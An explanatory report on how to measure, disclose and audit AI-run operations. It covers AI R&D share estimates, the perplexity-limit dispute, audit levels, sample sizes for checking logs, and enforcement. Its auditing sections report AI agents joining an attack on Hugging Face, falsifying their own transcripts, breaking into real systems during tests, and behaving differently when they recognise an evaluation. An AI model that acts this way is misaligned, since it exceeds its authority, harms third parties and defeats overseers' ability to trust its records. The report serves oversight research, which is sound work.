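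Other rules govern conduct more than reporting. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from relying on an algorithm alone to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make the decision. Patients learn when their own care is refused, but the law doesn't require insurers to publish how often their professionals disagree with the algorithm.

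### The 26% estimate

AI developers have started to propose measures of their own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first measure, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Wheatley explains that an AI that leads, rather than just helps, makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

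An AI's percentage of the work depends on how one divides and weighs the work. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 tasks. Claude leads 26 that would each take a person an hour, and people lead 74 that each take eight hours. Claude's share is 26% by number of tasks but about 4% by hours.

The raters may also make mistakes. If Claude really led 20% of the work, and the rating model judged 90% of all cases correctly, it would report

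0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%.

The low February figure is some evidence against this. A rater that wrongly credited Claude in a tenth of cases would have reported about 10% in February, but the figure was below 1%. So unless the work became harder to judge in between, the growth is probably real, even if the level is uncertain.

How a given share affects the speed of research is also unclear. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Yet METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* and reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If so, much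 of the benefit must come from Claude's help with work that people lead, which the 26% leaves out.

METR's own figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

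Counting code instead of tasks can overstate AI's contribution. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has argued that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value, so AI's share of the code can rise much faster than useful output.

### The argument over perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a more mathematical unit that November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in fragments called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, then

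loss = the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss.

In an essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, says he wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none would cross until they could monitor AI behavior well enough. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, followed with an essay on November 30, but neither essay provides for an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

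OpenAI also published its own pretraining losses, which was a real disclosure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that the losses of 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and have fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions this doubt in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but does not agree with it.

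Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve and several objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss covers only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, and not *reinforcement learning*, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. The comparison below uses Anthropic's index of general capability, where higher is better.

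| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third on the index. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's losses hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Anyone judging progress by loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI made almost none in that time.

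Kaplan also worries that a cap on loss would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The cap might also only halve the pace of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best ones overall, though Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily applies to the leading closed models.

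Even for pretraining, developers' loss figures are not comparable. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one developer splits the page into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90 per token. If the other splits it into 1,200, its loss is 0.75. If developers had to stop training once loss fell to 0.80 per token, the second would have to stop and the first could carry on. Anthropic is roughly in the second developer's position because it uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, as David Manheim (2026) observed in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*

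OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this is easy, and the arithmetic is. If the page has 3,600 characters, both models have a loss of 0.25 per character. But each company also tests its models on its own private code, which rivals cannot see and which may be easier or harder to predict. Kaplan says this means only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. To compare more than the slopes, the developers would need a shared secret text that none of them could train on, and someone to keep it.

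A developer near a limit could also cheat by deliberately making its model's perplexity worse. Zach Stein-Perlman commented under Manheim's post that this is surely easy to do while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Manheim thought most other measures would be easier to game, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

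### Who might write the definitions

Under the White House accord, the companies have promised to set standards themselves. They know the technology best, but the perplexity dispute shows why this is difficult. OpenAI proposed a measure that would make Anthropic look closer to the limit. OpenAI may not have intended that effect, but Anthropic had to explain why the rule needed adjusting.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim, Martin and three colleagues had already proposed another approach, a permanent board that keeps revising the standards for AI audits, somewhat as the FASB and IASB do for accounting. They argue that writing fixed standards is "actively harmful", because many bodies publish inconsistent ones that soon go out of date. New abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow. People connect models to other software and use them in ways the auditors never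 tested, and a harmless model can become dangerous when some other tool improves. The board's auditors would examine how a company builds and monitors its systems as well as the finished model, and would see confidential material without publishing it, as financial auditors do.

Reports from different periods would be somewhat harder to compare if a board kept revising its standards. For example, if the definition of work "led" by AI changes between two quarters, nobody can tell whether a rise from 26% to 40% is real. The board could make companies report under both definitions for a year, though this would raise their reporting costs. A permanent board can also be slow. The FASB took almost twenty years to settle how companies should account for stock options.

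The comparison with the FASB also leaves out the SEC's role. Companies follow FASB standards because the SEC treats accounts that ignore them as misleading. A board without a regulator behind it would add one more set of standards to the many that Manheim and colleagues complain about. Most people who understand the measures work for the developers, so the board would also be open to the kind of quiet lobbying that shaped some accounting standards. Manheim and colleagues want the public and people harmed by AI to take part, but such people rarely have the time or money to argue over technical definitions for years.

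*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) looks instead to insurers, large customers and investors, who already have a financial reason to want the information. They could demand standard disclosures on matters such as how a company uses its computing power, how it intends a model to behave and how it tests the model against attack. An insurer would ask for better data because bad data costs it money, though it would care mainly about losses it might have to cover. The paper does not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

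One board might define the records common to all industries, such as what an action log contains, and leave each industry's regulator to define which results to report and what counts as a wrong decision. A single board could hardly define a wrong decision for insurers, hospitals and tax offices alike. American insurers already give state regulators yearly figures on claims, delays and lawsuits, so a report on their AI decisions could start from those figures.

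### A sample report for an insurer

Suppose a home insurer lets an AI system decide most of its claims. It might file the following quarterly report. The figures are invented.

| Item | Figure | Definition | How the insurer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 48,000 | Claims on which it sent a final answer | Persuade people with awkward claims to withdraw them |
| Decided by AI alone | 43,200 (90%) | No employee opened the file before the answer went out | Have an employee open each file and click "approve" |
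| Claims refused | 9,600 (20%) | Claims on which it paid nothing | Offer $50 instead of nothing |
| AI decisions overruled | 80 of 4,000 (2%) | Changes by staff who reviewed a random sample of AI decisions | Pick easy cases, or discourage staff from disagreeing |
| Planted errors caught | 120 of 300 (40%) | Wrong decisions it slipped into the reviewers' queue as a test | Plant obvious errors |
| Successful appeals | 384 of 960 (40%) | Appeals after which it paid more | Make appealing difficult, or settle strong cases before they count as appeals |
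| Incidents | 3, affecting 1,150 claims | A single fault that led to ten or more wrong decisions, or any action beyond the system's authority | Record one fault as several small ones |
| Complete records | 47,520 (99%) | Decisions whose log shows the model version, documents, policy term and authorization | Have the AI write a plausible reason afterward |

Some of this gaming would show up elsewhere in the report. The insurer began with 6,000 open claims and received 50,000. If it ended with 6,500 open, then 1,500 people withdrew, and the insurer would need to explain a jump in that number next quarter. The incident cutoff is a bright line like those in the old lease standard, so the insurer should also have to list faults that affected fewer than ten claims.

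The planted errors make it possible to estimate the true error rate from the overruling rate. Reviewers changed 2% of the decisions they saw but caught only 40% of the errors planted to test them. If real errors are equally hard to spot, and the reviewers never overrule a correct decision, the true error rate is about 2% / 0.4, or 5%. That would mean about 2,160 wrong decisions among the 43,200 that AI made alone, far more than the 384 corrected on appeal. But if the insurer planted easier errors and the reviewers caught 80% of them, the estimate would fall to 2.5% without any improvement in the system, so somebody other than the insurer should probably choose the errors.

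Counts also need dollar figures beside them. If the refused claims averaged $6,000 and the rest $1,500, the insurer refused 20% of claims but half of the money people asked for.

The second item may be the hardest to define. An employee who opens 600 files in an eight-hour day spends an average of 48 seconds on each, yet under this definition AI decided none of them alone. Requiring the insurer to publish the median time staff spend on a file would expose this, but managers could distort the figure by telling staff to leave each file open for ten minutes.

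## Auditing and enforcing reports on AI-run operations

An insurer that reports on its own AI system faces the same temptations as a company that reports its own profit. In finance, auditors, shareholders' lawsuits, the SEC and whistleblowers all counter those temptations. But each relies on something an AI-run operation may lack, such as a share price or a record that stays the same when somebody inspects it.

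### Four levels of AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for developers of the most capable AI models. Outside experts would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would see confidential information and examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and any models it uses only internally. If they examined only public products, they might approve a well-controlled chatbot while staff used a riskier model internally.

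The proposal has four levels of assurance.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can use | What could still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the insides of key systems, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
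| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, continuous monitoring, any record or employee | Collusion, tampered monitoring equipment |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 audits for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. Audits at the lower two are better at finding mistakes than fraud, so a level 1 audit is closer to an accountant's review of a 10-Q than to a full financial audit.

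An auditor's opinion on last year's accounts stays relevant because it covers a period that has ended, but an AI system can change soon after an audit, for instance if the developer connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each opinion on an AI system to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes.

They borrow other ideas from financial auditing, including the distinction between error and fraud and an overseer modeled on the PCAOB. They cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings, and want progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors.

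Their proposal does not cover companies that only use other developers' models, so it leaves out the insurer. They say an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company outsources its payroll, and they can rely on another auditor's report about the payroll firm's controls. The insurer's auditor could use an audit of the developer in the same way and concentrate on the claims.

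### Internal auditors and overseers

Some of the checking could begin inside the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that reports to the board and can see information a developer would not show outsiders. The department would check the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and logging), and the rules on who can approve a release. Findings about models are the most expensive to produce and go out of date fastest. Developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual check would be out of date for most of the year.

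WorldCom's internal auditors found a fraud that its outside auditor had missed, but they had to bypass the executive who supervised them day to day. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining a chief auditor on the company's staff with outside specialists. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors alone independent enough to reassure the public.

*Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, collects proposals from a public consultation. One would make public companies that develop or use AI assess their internal controls over it every year and have an auditor attest to the assessment, much as section 404 requires for financial reporting. Others include a PCAOB-like board to train auditors and check their qualifications, and a federal regulator covering all industries. The audit firm PwC, which would stand to gain a lot of work, recommended financial reporting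 as the "gold standard".

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable. It focuses mainly on auditors the company has not hired, such as academics, journalists and regulators, who need a legal right to information and protection from being sued for using it. The paper also proposes a national incident reporting system, which would help auditors decide where to look, and a board to oversee the auditors.

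### How much an auditor needs to see

Developers resist giving outsiders internal access to their models, partly to protect trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether more data or computing power could make up for less access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying each auditor's size, the number of questions it could ask, and how many of the audited model's internal layers it could see.

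Data and computing power mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. For example, suppose the insurer's system refuses 24% of claims from one district and 20% from another. With 100 claims from each, chance alone could move the measured difference by about 11 percentage points either way, but with 4,000 from each, the margin is less than 2 points. The auditor needs only the system's decisions to make this comparison.

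Access mattered most in the task of catching a dishonest developer, who sometimes passed off the model's answer to a different question as its answer to the auditor's question. Seeing the model's internal layers greatly helped the auditor spot the switch. In the lie-detection task, which used four large language models, access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit. More access did not always help detect kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on.

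The first two tasks used small models that the researchers built themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to commercial systems. Still, the results suggest that an auditor can check an insurer for discrimination without examining the model's internals, but may need to examine them if it suspects cheating.

### Audits so far, and who paid

Audits so far have been voluntary for developers and mostly narrow. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested models before release at public expense. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its own models among the first level 1 audits.

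The best-documented case followed an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another joined in the attack during a test of their hacking ability. A disclosure law cannot make managers report something they have not noticed, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know the attack was happening.

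OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate, on terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no fee, as is its policy, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The three worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and answered seven agreed questions. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could not question the main model involved.

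METR says that OpenAI answered questions openly and invited its team back twice, the second time to provide a more complete set of transcripts. It also states whether OpenAI had cut anything important without acknowledging it. An accounting firm would still refuse to give an opinion on a company's accounts under such terms. METR did not offer such an opinion, and it did not check OpenAI's own report on the incident.

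Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. Employers or their software suppliers pay for the audits. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation.

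### Checking a million decisions

Suppose the insurer receives 50,000 claims in a quarter and its AI system logs 20 actions for each, such as reading a document or approving a payment, for a total of a million entries. Auditors can use the same formula they use for invoices to calculate how many randomly chosen entries to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one improper action.

| Improper actions in the log | Entries to check |
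|---|---|
| 10,000 (1 in 100) | About 300 |
| 1,000 (1 in 1,000) | About 3,000 |
| 100 (1 in 10,000) | About 29,500 |
| 10 (1 in 100,000) | About 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

In the last row, the chance of finding the action equals the share of the log that the auditor checks, so a 95% chance requires checking 95% of the log.

A clean random sample can therefore support a statement such as "fewer than one action in a thousand was improper," but it cannot show that the system never did something. This matters less for ordinary mistakes, because software faults tend to repeat. In the insurer's invented report, faults affected 1,150 of 48,000 claims, so a sample of 124 claims would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim. But if the system sends every customer's medical records to a stranger just once, a sample will almost certainly miss it. The insurer has to prevent that kind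 of action, for example by making it impossible without a person's approval.

The numbers in the table are also correct only if reviewers recognize every improper action they see. The insurer's staff caught only 40% of planted errors. At that rate, finding an improper action that occurs once in a thousand takes about 7,500 checks instead of 3,000, and someone who read the whole log would have a 40% chance of noticing an improper action that occurred only once.

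An AI reviewer can read every record it is given, which makes sampling less necessary, but some records may be left out of the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did during tests, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which the company found while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to read, and the scan found no other case as serious.

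A larger sample of the original transcripts would still have missed the fourth case, because its transcript was not among them. Financial auditors have the same trouble finding debts that a company never recorded. The wider scan is more reassuring, but it depends partly on Claude recognizing misconduct by other versions of Claude. AI reviewers can also raise too many false alarms. If one wrongly flags 1% of proper actions, people would have to investigate about 10,000 false alarms among the insurer's million entries.

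The log may also be false. OpenAI's agents worked out how to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Accounting ledgers can also be wrong, through mistakes or fraud, but here the system being examined had altered its own record. The insurer should therefore record its system's actions with separate software that the system cannot alter.

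### Systems that recognize a test

Unlike an invoice, an AI model may behave differently if it thinks someone is testing it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether an AI behaves as people intend. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

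The 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to showing how often it did. From the model's internal activity, the company linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

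Suppose, as a worst case, that a model breaks the rules in 1% of real cases but never when it identifies a case as a likely test, which it does in 96% of tests. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests should expect to see 0.4 violations on average, compared with 10 in 1,000 real cases, and has a 67% chance of seeing none.

Volkswagen fooled regulators in this way by selling diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Similarly, auditors of an insurer's system could check its decisions on real claims or submit invented claims through the ordinary website. If the system behaves well because any claim could be a test, customers still get proper decisions. But auditors cannot learn from real claims how the system would act in a rare emergency, so they will still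 need artificial tests for that.

### Who could sue

If the insurer's report is false, its shareholders may be able to sue, but only if it has public shares and their price falls. A customer whose $6,000 claim it wrongly refused can sue for breach of contract without the report. In 2023 the families of two elderly patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used a faulty algorithm to cut off the patients' nursing care. The company denied that the algorithm made coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the contract claims go ahead. Ordinary law can work when each loss is large, and published figures on successful appeals would help such plaintiffs find one another.

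Private lawsuits work badly when each person's loss is small. Suppose an insurer falsely reports that people review every refusal, and 100,000 customers each pay $20 more for their policies as a result. Together they lose $2 million, but nobody will sue over $20. A class action could combine the claims, but an insurance policy has no market price to support a presumption of reliance, so each customer might have to prove that they relied on the report.

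A law could instead set a fixed payment for each person affected. Illinois makes companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without permission liable for $1,000 for a negligent violation. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. But federal courts limit this approach. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages for this, because the bureau had not sent the others' reports to anyone.

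State courts can be more generous, but the amount of damages still matters. At $1,000 per person, one false line in the insurer's report would cost it $100 million, so it would report as little as it could. A law would also have to let people sue over missing items, since investors generally can't under Rule 10b-5. California and New York avoided these questions by leaving enforcement of their laws on frontier developers to the state attorney general.

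### What an agency would need

Because private suits are this weak, reporting on AI-run operations has to rely more on public enforcement than financial reporting does. Public enforcement would start with a duty to report the right incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's narrow definition of a critical incident.

An agency would also need to be able to find out what happened in an incident. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. An agency should be able to order a company to preserve its logs, question employees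 under oath, and suspend a system while it investigates. The EU's AI Office already has some of these powers over developers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to withdraw it.

The staff needed for routine checks is easier to estimate. Reviewing 3,000 log entries at five minutes each takes 250 hours. Doing that once a year for 300 companies takes 75,000 hours, or about 42 full-time inspectors, not counting the time to follow up on what they find. AI could reduce the number of inspectors, but the agency would then need engineers to check the AI.

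Enforcement of New York City's hiring law suffered from a lack of expertise. The city agency mostly waited for complaints and received very few. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. This fits Jackson and Roe's finding that a regulator's resources matter more than its formal powers.

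### Employees who talk to auditors

Employees exposed more corporate frauds than the SEC did, and they may matter even more at AI companies, where outsiders see so little. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

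Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter says that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that the way the dismissals were handled may have made colleagues afraid to disagree openly. OpenAI did not say which information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

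Either account suggests a gap in the rules. A company has to be able to punish leaks, but an auditor learns little if employees risk their jobs by answering its questions. California's law on frontier developers protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on it. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. The law could protect truthful answers to an accredited auditor who must keep them confidential, while still letting a company dismiss someone who sends the same material to a competitor.

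Rewards for informants would be harder to copy from securities law. An informant who received 30% of California's maximum penalty would get $300,000, which may not tempt a researcher who holds valuable shares in the company.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Trade secrets are a better reason to restrict what an auditor publishes than to restrict what it sees. An auditor that works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally, but financial auditors have long worked for competing companies. An AI auditor can also work on the developer's premises and publish only its conclusions. OpenAI let METR quote no more than thirty passages of its agents' raw reasoning, and METR still produced a detailed report.

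*Security.* Giving more people access to a model creates more chances for someone to steal it, and the tests themselves can be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI resumed most testing about two months later. Some technology lets an auditor test a model without being able to copy it, but Brundage and colleagues say that people have tried it only on small systems. For now, deep access to the most powerful models is risky. An audit of the insurer would carry much less risk, because most of the evidence is in its claims files.

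Auditors of frontier developers are at risk of capture because there are few developers, so an auditor will depend heavily on each one. An auditor with six equal clients gets 17% of its fees from each, above the 10% or 15% that often counts as a threat to independence in other fields. A central fund, like the one that paid auditors in Gujarat, would remove the financial dependence. But METR took no fee from OpenAI and still felt some pressure. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Auditors therefore need a legal right of access as well as independent funding.

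An audit can falsely reassure the public. A level 1 auditor might report that it found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing, and the public might conclude that the model is safe. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader accuses OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader suggests that the law should require outside investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. Publishing the terms and the level of assurance helps. The reader could make this criticism because METR had published its terms. But investors still misunderstand audit opinions after decades of explanation, so disclosure alone won't prevent false reassurance. A regulator could also bar companies from advertising an audit unless they state, just as prominently, what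 the auditor was not allowed to examine.
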